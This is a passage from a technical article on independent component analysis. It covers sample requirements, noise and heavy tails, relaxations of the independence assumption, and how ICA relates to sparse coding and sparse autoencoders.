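| Smoothed SGD | d² | 590,000 |
| Plain SGD | d³ | 450 million |
| FastICA, one step from a random start | d⁴ | 350 billion |

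### Many strongly non-Gaussian directions

The 350 billion figure assumes a single non-Gaussian direction, and real data may need fewer samples. With d independent non-Gaussian sources, a random start overlaps slightly with all of them. The useful part of the first update then has length about 1/d instead of d^(−3/2), so the same rough calculation gives d³ samples instead of d⁴. The useful part is also proportional to the excess kurtosis, so the estimated number of samples is inversely proportional to its square. Sources with excess kurtosis 30 would need about a hundredth as many samples as Laplace sources, which have excess kurtosis 3.

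Natural images are easier. Ricci and colleagues ran FastICA on patches from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and measured its performance by the contrast function on separate test patches. FastICA made no progress with 2d samples, but with 2d² it found a non-Gaussian direction from the start. They attribute this to the strong non-Gaussianity of images. The fourth moment along the directions found was more than twice that along random directions, but it varied with patch size, so this explanation remains tentative.

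Directions learned at the same time can also interfere with each other. *Learnability and Competition in High-Dimensional Multi-Component ICA* (Genç, Demir and Doğan, 2026) analyses SGD that learns several directions at once and keeps them perpendicular. If two estimates start close to the same source, only one converges to it, and the other must move away before it can learn a different source. This slows learning and requires smaller steps. As the step size increases, sources become unrecoverable one by one, starting with those that have the largest higher-order moments. The analysis assumes that every estimate already overlaps substantially with some source, so it does not cover the initial search that makes FastICA so demanding.

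### How Gaussian noise biases whitening

Because Gaussian noise adds to the covariance, whitening does not make the mixing directions perpendicular, and more samples do not fix this.

In the earlier example with directions a₁ = (2, 2) and a₂ = (3, 1), adding independent noise of variance 1 to each measurement changes the diagonal of the covariance matrix from 13 and 5 to 14 and 6. After whitening with this matrix, the two directions are 71 degrees apart. An algorithm that returns perpendicular directions must therefore get at least one wrong by more than 9 degrees.

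*Noise-corrected* methods use a different matrix. Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Evaluation of Noisy ICA Solutions*, describe several that build a matrix C = ADAᵀ, where D is diagonal, from fourth-order cumulants or similar statistics that ignore Gaussian noise. If A and D are invertible, then

aᵢᵀC⁻¹aⱼ = 0 for any two different sources i and j.

The mixing directions are thus perpendicular with respect to C, even though the noise covariance is unknown. If some sources have positive kurtosis and others negative, D has entries of both signs, so C cannot serve as a covariance matrix. The PEGI algorithm avoids this problem by using C⁻¹ directly in a power iteration.

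Correcting for noise helps most when there is plenty of data. In one simulation by Kumar and colleagues with nine sources, a method that ignores noise did best up to about 10,000 samples. Beyond that, its bias exceeded its sampling error, and a noise-corrected method did better.

They also compared methods on five noisy on/off sources with 100,000 samples. The table shows the median error, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 8. CHF is their noise-corrected method based on the characteristic function.

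| Excess kurtosis of the sources | CHF | PEGI | FastICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 994 | 1.524 | 0.007 | 0.024 |
| 95 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.027 |
| 0.13 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 0.070 |
| 0 | 0.029 | 1.802 | Did not converge |

None of the three methods works well in every row of the table. PEGI relies on kurtosis, so it fails when the kurtosis is zero. CHF fails at the other extreme, where each source is active only 0.1% of the time and its characteristic function is close to 1.

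### Heavy tails and outliers

Fourth moments weight extreme values heavily. Among 100,000 samples, one that lies 20 standard deviations from the mean adds 20⁴/100,000 = 1.6 to the fourth moment. The excess kurtosis of a uniform source is only 1.2 in absolute value, so a single recording error can create a false direction.

Heavy-tailed sources cause the same problem without any errors in the data. The error of an average depends on the variance of the averaged quantity, and the variance of s⁴ depends on the eighth moment of s. Auddy and Yuan therefore assume moments slightly above order eight. A Student t variable with five degrees of freedom has excess kurtosis 6, but its eighth moment is infinite. Estimates of its kurtosis therefore converge slowly and can jump when an extreme value arrives.

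Contrast functions that grow slowly, such as log cosh s, reduce the influence of extreme values. The characteristic function limits it further because each sample contributes a number of magnitude 1, and CHF requires only finite variance. But Kumar and colleagues cite a proof that FastICA with log cosh, which they call tanh after its derivative, tends to return false solutions for some source distributions.

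Deleting extreme samples is risky when sources are sparse. A source of variance 1 that is active on 0.1% of samples, at a fixed strength and with either sign, is about 32 standard deviations from zero whenever it is active. Deleting every sample beyond 20 standard deviations along its direction would therefore remove all the samples in which the source is active.

### Checking an estimate

Repeated random starts show whether the search depends on where it begins. Kumar and colleagues choose among the resulting solutions with a score that compares the joint characteristic function of the recovered signals with the product of their individual ones, after correcting for Gaussian noise. In one simulation, picking the best of 30 starts reduced the average error of CHF from 0.51 to 0.39, so some poor solutions remained. Their bound on the score's sampling error scales roughly as √(d³/n) for d sources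 and n samples, so with 768 sources the bound guarantees little without hundreds of millions of samples.

Restarting the algorithm on the same data cannot rule out directions that fit chance features of those data. Resampling can expose such directions, because a direction that depends on a few samples usually changes or disappears when we refit the model without those samples. Wang and Seigal ran a test of this kind by comparing two halves of the CIFAR-10 patches.

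A more direct test is to measure excess kurtosis on held-out data. Along the direction that points at one of 100,000 samples, it is about 5.9 on those samples but close to zero on new ones, whereas along the direction of a Laplace source it stays near 3 on both.

An estimate can pass all these tests and still be wrong. An equal mixture of two Laplace sources has excess kurtosis 1.5, so it also looks non-Gaussian on held-out data even though it is not a source. Whitening noisy data introduces the same bias in both halves of a dataset, and more data make the estimate more stable without removing that bias.

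### More sources than measurements

The lower bounds on the number of samples also apply to the overcomplete case. Given data from a complete model, an analyst can simulate extra sources and add them to the measurements along known directions. A method that works for every overcomplete matrix would then also solve the complete problem, so in the worst case it cannot need fewer samples than the complete problem does.

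The efficient methods are harder to extend to k > d. Auddy and Yuan's algorithm depends on whitening to make the directions perpendicular, which is impossible when k > d. The noise correction also fails, because A has no inverse and C no longer makes the directions perpendicular. The score of Kumar and colleagues requires inverting the estimated matrix. Fourier PCA and the alternating updates of Anandkumar and colleagues have finite-sample guarantees for k > d, under the conditions described earlier. Comparing directions between two halves of the data also works for any number of sources.

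Extra sources also make each projection of the data more Gaussian. Each source has a projection in which it contributes its largest share of the variance. With d measurements, k sources and no noise, this share averages exactly d/k over the sources. If there are ten times as many sources as measurements, a typical source therefore contributes a tenth of the variance and only a hundredth of its excess kurtosis. For a Laplace source, that is 0.03, which takes about 107,000 samples to distinguish from zero even when we already know which projection to test. A sparse source with excess kurtosis 97 still contributes 0.97.

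## How far can the independence assumption be relaxed?

Real sources are often dependent. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, observed that the components ICA returns are often clearly dependent. Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, point out that for some data no linear transformation produces independent components. A weaker assumption is useful if it rules out enough other matrices to determine A. All models in this section assume that A is square and invertible.

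### Independent groups of sources

*Independent subspace analysis* divides the sources into groups. The groups are independent of each other, but the members of a group may depend on each other in any way. If S₁, …, Sₘ are the groups and A₁, …, Aₘ the matching blocks of columns, the model is

x = A₁S₁ + … + AₘSₘ.

For any invertible matrix M of the right size, A₁S₁ = (A₁M)(M⁻¹S₁), and M⁻¹S₁ is still independent of the other groups. The data can therefore determine at most the subspace spanned by the columns of A₁, not the individual columns.

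The model needs another restriction, because otherwise we could put all the sources into a single group and learn nothing. Theis reports in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* that Cardoso introduced the model without proving identifiability, and that Hyvärinen and Hoyer later studied groups of equal size with a specific form of dependence inside each group. Theis lets the group sizes vary but requires each group to be *irreducible*, which means that no invertible linear transformation splits it into two independent parts. A group made of two independent coin flips fails this requirement, even after a rotation, because rotating it back separates the flips. The two coordinates of a random point on a circle are irreducible, because if two linear combinations of them were independent, their possible values would fill a grid or a parallelogram instead of a closed curve.

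Theis's theorem states that data with finite covariance and no independent Gaussian part split into irreducible groups in only one way, up to the order of the groups and an invertible transformation within each. Comon's theorem is essentially the case where every group has one member. Theis's theorem also covers data with a Gaussian part, which forms one extra block whose subspace is also unique. Theis only sketched the proof, but *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (Gutch and Theis, 2012) later proved uniqueness for all data with finite covariance. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (Garrote-López and Stephenson, 2024) studies the same kind of model algebraically, through its cumulant tensors. Every entry that involves sources from different groups is zero, so the tensors consist of blocks.

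A common way to find the subspaces is to run ordinary ICA and then sort the components into groups. Theis tried three ICA algorithms on a mixture of a two-dimensional group and a single source, 100 times each. None of them ever recovered the original mixing matrix, as the theory predicts, but two of the three did find the right subspaces. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, prove that this two-step method works for certain groups, such as those with elliptical symmetry and pairs whose distribution is unchanged by a 90-degree rotation. The general condition, which *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution* spells out, concerns the entropy H of weighted sums within a group. For all weights with w₁² + w₂² + … = 1, it requires

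H(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) ≥ w₁²H(s₁) + w₂²H(s₂) + …

For independent variables this inequality always holds. For dependent ones it can fail, and then the two-step method has no guarantee.

### Sources that share a scale

*Topographic ICA* assumes a particular kind of dependence. Each source is a product

sᵢ = σᵢεᵢ,

where the εᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance 1, and the positive scales σᵢ are independent of them but may depend on each other. Suppose two sources have the same scale σ. They are uncorrelated, because ε₁ and ε₂ are independent and average zero. Their squares, or *energies*, are correlated, with covariance equal to the variance of σ². The two sources therefore tend to be large on the same samples, but the sign of one says nothing about the sign of the other.

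Hyvärinen and colleagues arrange the sources on a line or grid and let neighbours share part of their scale:

σᵢ = φ(h(i, 1)u₁ + h(i, 2)u₂ + …).

Here the uₖ are independent and non-negative, φ is a monotonic function, and h(i, k) is 1 if i and k are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Two sources whose neighbourhoods do not overlap are independent. If the neighbourhoods are separate blocks, the model becomes a version of independent subspace analysis.

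The likelihood of this model contains an integral that nobody can compute exactly, so Hyvärinen and colleagues maximise an approximation. Let W be the estimate of A⁻¹, with rows wᵢᵀ. The objective is

Σₜ Σⱼ G(Σᵢ h(i, j)(wᵢᵀx(t))²) + n log |det W|,

where t runs over the n samples. The innermost sum is the total energy in the neighbourhood of source j. A typical choice for G(y) is −√y, apart from constants. For whitened data W is a rotation, so the last term is constant.

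This objective orders the sources because it is higher when sources that are active together sit next to each other. Suppose the sources lie on a long line, each with one neighbour on either side, and a sample has two active sources of strength 1. If the two are far apart, each appears alone in three neighbourhoods, and the square roots add up to 6. If they are adjacent, two neighbourhoods contain both and two contain one, so the sum falls to 2√2 + 2, or about 4.83.

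Image patches were the main motivation for relaxing the independence assumption. In *Independent Component Analysis and its Extensions as Models of Natural Image Statistics*, Hoyer and Hyvärinen describe how ICA represents a small window of a photograph as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. The patterns change with the algorithm's starting point, and Hyvärinen and colleagues suspect that the full set of candidates is larger than one run can estimate, perhaps infinite. They also cite evidence that the main dependence between such components is a strong correlation of energies.

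In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen reports that a simplified topographic ICA trained on natural images reproduces three properties of the primary visual cortex: the receptive fields of simple cells, which respond to an edge at a particular place and angle; those of complex cells, which tolerate small shifts of the edge; and the layout of these cells. This suggests that shared scales describe images well, though it does not test recovery.

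### Zeros in a single cumulant tensor

Topographic ICA was introduced without a proof that its sources determine A. Mesters and Zwiernik supplied one by examining how much of the independence assumption identifiability proofs use. After whitening, only a rotation remains to be found. Independence sets every off-diagonal entry of the sources' cumulant tensors to zero at every order, which gives far more constraints than are needed to determine the rotation.

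By their first theorem, if the sources' cumulant tensor of a single order r ≥ 3 is diagonal, with at most one zero on the diagonal, then A is determined up to the order and signs of its columns. The other cumulant tensors can have any entries.

Sources that share scales satisfy this at order three, because

E[sᵢsⱼsₖ] = E[σᵢσⱼσₖ]E[εᵢεⱼεₖ],

and the second factor is zero unless i = j = k. So if at most one of the sources has a zero third cumulant, the third-order tensor determines A even though the sources are dependent.

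For symmetric sources, the third-order tensor is zero, and the fourth-order tensor is usually not diagonal, since correlated energies make entries like cum(s₁, s₁, s₂, s₂) non-zero. The second theorem permits non-zero entries wherever each source appears an even number of times. At order four, A is then determined if the sum over i of cum(sᵢ, sᵢ, sⱼ, sⱼ) is different for every source j.

### Pairwise mean independence

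Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, give up more of the zeros by replacing independence with a condition on averages. A source sᵢ is *mean independent* of sⱼ if E[sᵢ | sⱼ] = E[sᵢ], so knowing sⱼ does not change the expected value of sᵢ, though it may change its variance. The sources are *pairwise mean independent* if this holds for every ordered pair. They are *mean independent* if knowing all the other sources together does not change the expected value of any one source.

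The earlier example of two coin flips and their product is pairwise mean independent but not mean independent. Mean independence also depends on the order within a pair. If s₁ is uniform between −1 and 1 and s₂ = s₁², then s₁ has mean zero given any value of s₂, but the mean of s₂ given s₁ is s₁², which varies with s₁.

For sources with mean zero, pairwise mean independence gives

E[sᵢsⱼ^(r−1)] = E[sⱼ^(r−1) E[sᵢ | sⱼ]] = 0.

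It follows that the cumulants in which one source appears once and another fills all the remaining places are zero. At order four these are cum(sᵢ, sⱼ, sⱼ, sⱼ) for i ≠ j. With ten sources the fourth-order tensor has 715 distinct entries, and the three assumptions constrain very different numbers of them:

| Assumption | Entries that must be zero |
|---|---|
| Independence | 705 |
| Mean independence | 660 |
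| Pairwise mean independence | 90 |

The 90 zeros make the direction of each source a stationary point of the kurtosis. If we turn slightly from the direction of source j towards source i, the fourth cumulant of the projection changes in proportion to cum(sᵢ, sⱼ, sⱼ, sⱼ), plus much smaller terms, and this entry is zero for every i. The stationary point can be a maximum, a minimum or a saddle point, whereas the kurtosis method described earlier looks only for maxima of the absolute value. Ribot and colleagues showed earlier that a generic tensor with a full set of perpendicular stationary directions has only one such set. Therefore A is identifiable for generic pairwise mean independent sources.

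They also prove that dropping a single condition generally destroys identifiability. Suppose there are two sources, the order is four, and s₂ is no longer mean independent of s₁. The second direction then only has to be a stationary point of the fourth cumulant. Over a half circle of directions, the fourth cumulant has a maximum and a minimum, which are generally not perpendicular, and either could be the second direction.

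The theorem applies only to one tensor at a time. The wrong direction generally changes with the order, so combining two orders can exclude it. The argument also needs an even order. At odd orders the maximum and minimum lie on the same line, and there may be no other stationary direction, as when the third cumulant is proportional to t₂(t₁² + t₂²).

### Which sources are generic enough?

In ordinary ICA, "generic" means that at most one source is Gaussian. Being non-Gaussian is not enough here. For pairwise mean independent sources of variance 1, Ribot and colleagues give two tests:

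- At order three, at most one of the third cumulants is zero.
- At order four, all the fourth cumulants are different.

Both tests are exact for two sources. Ribot and colleagues state them for any number, but with three or more there are exceptions. Let each of three sources be the sum of an exponential variable, shifted to mean zero, and a coin flip. The exponentials are independent, and the third coin is minus the product of the other two. Any two of these sources are independent, and all three third cumulants equal 2, so the sources pass the first test. But the third cumulant in direction t is

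2(t₁³ + t₂³ + t₃³ − 3t₁t₂t₃),

which does not change under any rotation about the line through (1, 1, 1). The third-order tensor therefore leaves a continuous family of answers. At order four, the polynomial (t₁² + 2t₂² − 3t₃²)² has the distinct fourth cumulants 1, 4 and 9, yet it has a second set of perpendicular stationary directions. Such cases are exceptional, so the generic theorem stands, but passing a test does not guarantee uniqueness. Under full mean independence the third-order tensor is diagonal, and the first test is exact for any number of sources by Mesters and Zwiernik's theorem.

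A uniform random point on a circle fails both tests. Let s₁ = √2 cos θ and s₂ = √2 sin θ, where θ is a uniformly random angle. For any value of s₂, the two possible values of s₁ are equally likely and differ only in sign, so s₁ averages zero. By symmetry, the same is true of s₂ given s₁. The coordinates are therefore mean independent. Both third cumulants are zero, both fourth cumulants are −1.5, and the fourth cumulant in direction t is

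−1.5(t₁² + t₂²)²,

which is the same in every direction of unit length. No other statistic can help, because rotating the point leaves its whole distribution unchanged. If two such coordinates are among the sources of x, the data can determine the plane that a₁ and a₂ span, as in independent subspace analysis, but not the two directions in it.

The sources can be ambiguous even when their joint distribution is not spherically symmetric. Rotating the two uniform sources from the earlier example by 45 degrees makes them dependent, but they remain pairwise mean independent because their joint distribution is uniform on a square standing on its corner, which is symmetric about both axes. An analyst who assumes only pairwise mean independence cannot tell the original sources from the rotated ones, even with the exact distribution of the observations. The same is true of any two independent, symmetric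 sources with the same distribution. Pairwise mean independence therefore fails to identify the sources in some cases that Comon's theorem settles.

### When assuming independence gives the wrong answer

ICA can recover the wrong directions when sources share a scale. Let s₁ and s₂ be two coin flips multiplied by the same exponential variable, and rescale them to variance 1. The two sources have equal magnitude in every sample, so the points lie on the two diagonals. Each source has excess kurtosis 3, but their normalised sum and difference each have 9. A method that maximises kurtosis therefore returns a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂, the "cat+car" and "cat−car" directions. Pairwise mean independence of s₁ and s₂ is not enough to identify the right directions here either, because their fourth cumulants are equal.

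Mesters and Zwiernik simulated this kind of data with two sources that share an exponential scale, using 1,000 datasets of 200 samples each. The table gives the average error for four choices of ε. An error of zero is perfect, and a random rotation would average about 0.44.

| Distribution of ε | Their fourth-order method | Topographic ICA | FastICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
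| Student t | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Sharp central peak | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Two separate peaks | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.66 |

In the last row, which is close to the coin-flip example, FastICA does worse than a random guess. More data did not improve its accuracy in further simulations with Student t and two-peaked sources. Topographic ICA is excellent when the distribution of ε has one sharp peak and very poor when it has two peaks, because its objective assumes sparse sources.

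The good scores of Mesters and Zwiernik's method are harder to interpret. Both sources have the same distribution in each row, which violates the method's condition for identifying A at order four. In the Gaussian row, rotating the whitened data doesn't change their distribution, so no method should beat a random rotation by much, yet theirs averages 0.30. Something other than the data must have helped, perhaps the starting point of the search. The simulation is therefore good evidence that assuming independence can do harm, but weak evidence for the alternative.

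In a cleaner comparison, Ribot and colleagues mixed two sources with different fourth cumulants and gradually changed their joint distribution from independent to strongly dependent, keeping it pairwise mean independent throughout. Their algorithm searches for the rotation that brings the entries of the fourth-order cumulant tensor that are zero under pairwise mean independence (two entries for two sources) closest to zero. With a million samples, it recovered the sources at every level of dependence. FastICA and two other ICA methods recovered them only when the dependence was weak, and failed once the off-diagonal part of the tensor was about as large as the difference between the two fourth cumulants. At that level of dependence, the true directions are still stationary points of an ICA objective based on the tensor, but another rotation gives a higher value.

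Ribot and colleagues found that the number of random starts the search needs grows roughly like 10^(d−2), where d is the number of sources. Ten sources would need about 100 million starts, and with 25 starts the search already failed at five sources.

They also tried it on electrical recordings from a person's scalp, after reducing 64 electrodes to five principal components. With the best ICA solution, off-diagonal entries still made up 54% of the tensor's total size, so these components are far from independent. The entries that must be zero under pairwise mean independence could be reduced to 9%. Part of this difference is automatic, because the weaker assumption constrains only 20 of the 70 entries, while independence constrains 65. One of the recovered components matched the artifact that eye blinks produce, a common informal check for such data.

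### Correlated sources and overcomplete mixtures

These identifiability results require uncorrelated sources, except within a group in independent subspace analysis, where the choice of basis is arbitrary anyway. Features of a network that tend to occur on the same inputs would violate this requirement. If two sources have a correlation of 0.3, whitening places their directions about 107 degrees apart instead of 90. An algorithm that returns perpendicular directions then has an error that more data cannot remove, as with Gaussian noise. *Correlated topographic analysis* (Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues, 2013) does allow linear correlation, but only between neighbours in an ordering of the sources, so it replaces the independence assumption with one about which sources can be correlated.

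Ribot and colleagues leave the case of more sources than measurements open. Whitening no longer reduces A to a rotation there, and dependence also changes what a tensor decomposition means. Let p = a₁ᵀt and q = a₂ᵀt, and let c = cum(s₁, s₁, s₂, s₂), which is positive when two sources share a varying scale. This adds 6cp²q² to the fourth cumulant of the data in direction t, and

6p²q² = ½(p + q)⁴ + ½(p − q)⁴ − p⁴ − q⁴.

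Independent sources along a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂ would contribute exactly the first two terms. So if "cat" and "car" share a scale, their fourth-order tensor is the same as that of four independent sources, two of which lie along "cat+car" and "cat−car".

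## When is ICA the same as sparse coding?

*Sparse coding* looks for mixing directions that let a few active sources explain each sample. Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced the method in 1996 to learn patterns from photographs. It has the same objective as ICA under three conditions: there are as many sources as measurements and no noise, both methods search only for perpendicular directions in whitened data, and ICA assumes the source distribution that corresponds to the sparsity penalty. If any of these conditions fails, the two methods can give different directions even with unlimited data.

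### How a Laplace distribution becomes a penalty

Suppose x = As + e, where e is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each measurement, and the sources are independent Laplace variables with density proportional to exp(−θ|s|). By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of s given x is proportional to

exp(−|x − As|²/2σ²) exp(−θ(|s₁| + … + |sₖ|)).

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ² shows that the most probable s minimises

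|x − As|² + λ(|s₁| + … + |sₖ|), with λ = 2σ²θ.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the *L1 penalty*, the sum of absolute values. Together they form a sparse coding objective, which Olshausen (1996) derives in this way for a general penalty in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*. Each penalty corresponds to an assumed source distribution. For example, log(1 + s²), which Olshausen and Field also tried, corresponds to a distribution with heavier tails than the Laplace.

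Giving the sources a Gaussian distribution would put a penalty on their squares, but the model could then describe only the covariance of the data, as Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) point out in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*. Sparse coding therefore needs non-Gaussian sources, as ICA does.

With a single measurement x = s + e, the most probable s is exactly zero if |x| is at most λ/2. Otherwise it is x moved towards zero by λ/2. A Laplace source is never exactly zero, so these zeros come from choosing the most probable value.

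To learn A, Olshausen and Field's algorithm finds the best s for each x with A fixed, changes A slightly to reduce the average error, and repeats.

### Maximum likelihood and the determinant

Maximum likelihood chooses the A that gives the data the highest average log-probability. The density of x adds up the contributions of all possible sources:

p(x|A) = ∫ p(x|A, s)p(s) ds.

If A is invertible and there is no noise, only s = Wx contributes, where W = A⁻¹ has rows wⱼᵀ. The average log-likelihood is then

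E[log p₁(w₁ᵀx) + … + log p_d(w_dᵀx)] + log |det W|,

where pⱼ is the density assumed for source j. With Laplace densities, maximising this means minimising

θE[|w₁ᵀx| + … + |w_dᵀx|] − log |det W|.

The determinant accounts for how much W stretches or compresses volume. Without it, the best choice would be W = 0.

This is the objective of Infomax, an ICA algorithm that Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski published in 1995. They derived it by maximising the entropy of a neural network's outputs g(Wx), where g is an S-shaped function. Olshausen shows that maximising this entropy is the same as maximising the likelihood if g is the cumulative distribution function of the sources. The usual logistic g therefore corresponds to sources with excess kurtosis 1.2.

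For whitened data, W is a rotation and the determinant term is zero. ICA with Laplace densities then minimizes the average L1 penalty over rotations. This is sparse coding restricted to perpendicular directions and exact reconstruction. For two Laplace sources of variance 1, the average penalty, leaving out θ, is 1.41 in the true directions and 1.5 after a 45-degree rotation.

The methods also give similar results on photographs. In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, Bell and Sejnowski ran Infomax on Olshausen's preprocessed images and obtained localised, oriented patterns much like those from sparse coding.

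The assumed distribution does not have to be exactly right. With u = Wx, the Laplace objective has a stationary point where θE|uᵢ| = 1 for every i and E[sign(uᵢ)uⱼ] = 0 for every i ≠ j. Independent sources with mean zero satisfy the second condition whatever their distributions, and can be rescaled to satisfy the first. But this point may not be a maximum of the likelihood. Forré proves that when the assumed distributions are correct, the true solution is a stable endpoint of the usual gradient algorithm exactly when the model is identifiable.

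### What happens without the determinant

Olshausen and Field's algorithm replaces the integral over s with the largest value of the integrand. Olshausen justifies this by assuming little noise, so that the integrand has a narrow peak. But the volume of that peak depends on A. In the complete case it is proportional to 1/|det A|, so ignoring it removes the determinant from the objective.

The first consequence is that A grows without limit. Doubling A and halving s leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. Olshausen and Field therefore keep the columns of A at a fixed length, which Olshausen calls "rather ad hoc".

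Even with fixed lengths and the exact distribution of x, sparse coding can give the wrong directions. Take two Laplace sources with average absolute value 1, whose directions have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. With negligible noise, the average penalty for the true directions is 2. Moving each direction outwards by 6 degrees, so that they are 72 degrees apart, reduces the penalty to 1.94. The full likelihood is higher for the true directions, because adding log |det A| to the penalty gives 1.86 for them and 1.89 for the wrong ones.

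Sparse coding can correct this bias and find non-perpendicular directions without the determinant if the sources are exactly zero often enough. Any small change to the two directions increases the average penalty if each source is independently zero with a probability greater than the cosine of the angle between the directions. For directions 60 degrees apart, each source must be zero more than half the time.

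### What replaces the determinant when k exceeds d

In the overcomplete case, many sets of sources fit the same x, and the integral over them is usually intractable. The integrand's peak stays wide in some directions however small the noise is. In the earlier example with three Laplace sources and two measurements, the integral over the free number t is 1.09 times the peak's height for x = (1, 1) and 1.51 times its height for x = (2, 1).

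Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding*, approximate the peak by a Gaussian centred on the most probable sources ŝ. This gives

log p(x|A) ≈ log p(ŝ) − |x − Aŝ|²/2σ² − ½ log det H + constant,

with H = AᵀA/σ² + C. The diagonal matrix C contains the second derivatives of −log p(s) at ŝ. A large determinant of H means a sharp peak with little volume.

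If A is square and the noise is very small, the first part of H dominates, and −½ log det H becomes log |det W| plus a constant. The new term therefore generalises the determinant term in ICA. When k > d, AᵀA is singular, so the curvature in directions that do not affect x has to come from C. The logarithm of a Laplace density has no curvature away from zero, so Lewicki and Sejnowski replace it with a smooth approximation.

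They tested the algorithm on three and four sources mixed into two measurements. In every case the learned directions matched the true ones, though the lengths were less accurate. Fourth-order cumulants alone could not have identified three Laplace sources from two measurements, but the likelihood is not limited to cumulants of a single order. On recorded speech, a learned dictionary of 128 patterns for 64-sample segments needed 2.19 bits per sample, compared with 3.86 for a Fourier dictionary of the same size. This is evidence that the learned dictionary codes speech efficiently, but not that it recovers the true sources.

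Lewicki and Olshausen applied the same approximation to images. Their update for A is Olshausen and Field's update plus a term for the volume of the peak, which makes the separate rescaling step unnecessary.

Le, Karpenko and colleagues, in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, avoid the integral altogether. Their method, *reconstruction ICA*, drops the requirement that the rows of W be perpendicular, which more than d rows cannot meet, and adds a reconstruction penalty instead. With a weight μ and up to the exact choice of sparsity penalty, it minimises the average of

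|w₁ᵀx| + … + |wₖᵀx| + μ|WᵀWx − x|².

For whitened data, the average of |WᵀWx − x|² is the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. If W is square, this is zero only when W is a rotation, as in standard ICA. If k > d, it can be zero even when the rows of W are not perpendicular. But a value of zero does not guarantee k different directions, because some rows could be zero or repeated. The estimates Wx are linear in x, so they cannot equal the sources in an overcomplete model.

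### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE replaces the optimisation for each x with a trained encoder, and in one case the usual encoder gives the exact solution. Suppose the columns of A are perpendicular with length 1, and the sources are exponential, so that they are never negative. The sparse coding objective then splits into a separate problem for each source, with the solution

sⱼ = ReLU(aⱼᵀx − λ/2).

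This is a one-layer encoder with weights Aᵀ and bias −λ/2. When k > d, the columns of A cannot all be perpendicular to each other, and no one-layer encoder of this kind recovers every sparse combination of them.

The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the sources and what they use to control the scale of A:

| Method | Estimate of s | Control of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-likelihood ICA | A⁻¹x | log \|det W\| |
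| Olshausen and Field | Optimisation for each x | Fixed column lengths |
| Lewicki and Sejnowski | Optimisation for each x | −½ log det H |
| Reconstruction ICA | Wx | Reconstruction with Wᵀ |
| SAE with an L1 penalty | ReLU(Wx + b) | Fixed column lengths |

Many SAEs replace the L1 penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and sets the others to zero. The scale of A then needs no control, because rescaling does not change the number of active entries. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) treat these SAEs as estimators of the dictionary in sparse coding. They point out that ReLU and TopK usually allow only positive strengths, so a trained dictionary often contains both a direction and its near opposite. In ICA, such a pair would be one source that takes both signs.

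Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data return nearly the same directions and codes. This property is easier to test than recovery of the true A, but weaker, because every run could return the same wrong directions.

### Independent sources that are not sparse

A sparsity penalty can fail where ICA succeeds, for example with two independent uniform sources. If both have variance 1, their average L1 penalty is 1.73 in the true directions and 1.63 after a rotation of 45 degrees. These are the largest and smallest values among all rotations of the whitened data. Sparse coding and ICA with Laplace densities therefore both return the sum and difference of the sources, the equivalents of "cat+car" and "cat−car". ICA recovers the sources themselves if it maximises absolute kurtosis or assumes a sub-Gaussian distribution.

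The likelihood makes the reason clearer. Maximising it is equivalent to minimising the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the true distribution of x is from the model's. In the complete case without noise, this divergence is the sum of two parts:

- the mutual information of the outputs, which measures their dependence
- the divergence of each output's distribution from the assumed one, added over the outputs.

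Rotating the uniform sources makes them dependent, which increases the first part. But the rotated outputs are closer to Laplace variables, and the second part falls by more than the first rises. An ICA algorithm that also learns the source distributions can make the second part small for any rotation, so it mainly minimises the dependence.

### Sparse sources that are not independent

Suppose two features, such as "written in French" and "written in German", are each active on 30% of inputs, always at strength 1 and never together. Their correlation is −0.43, so whitening places their directions about 65 degrees apart. If an ICA algorithm returns perpendicular directions, at least one of them will be off by more than 12 degrees in the whitened data.

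Sparse coding works here if there is no noise, even though the sources are dependent. Every non-zero x lies along one of the two directions. If all columns have length 1, the L1 penalty of any exact code is at least the length of x, by the triangle inequality. Using the true directions as columns achieves this minimum for every input.

Sparse coding still needs the combinations of active sources to vary. For example, two sources that are always active together at a fixed ratio form a single direction in the data. Nelson and colleagues assume that any two sources sometimes occur apart, and they place further conditions on which combinations occur. They also require the directions in any two observed combinations, taken together, to be close enough to perpendicular. Under these assumptions, they prove that sparse codes are nearly identifiable even if the sources are not independent.

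### A dispute over brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in many small volumes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers often apply ICA to these data by treating each voxel as a sample and each time point as a measurement. A source is then a map of activity across the brain. Nothing in the biology implies that these maps are independent, yet ICA often gives useful results.

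Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, argued that the two most common algorithms, Infomax and FastICA, work because the maps are sparse. They tested this on pairs of artificial maps, each with 100 by 100 pixels and one rectangular active region. Pixel values varied randomly around a mean of 2 inside the region and −1 outside. Moving one rectangle changes how much the two regions overlap, and therefore how dependent the maps are, without changing either map's own distribution.

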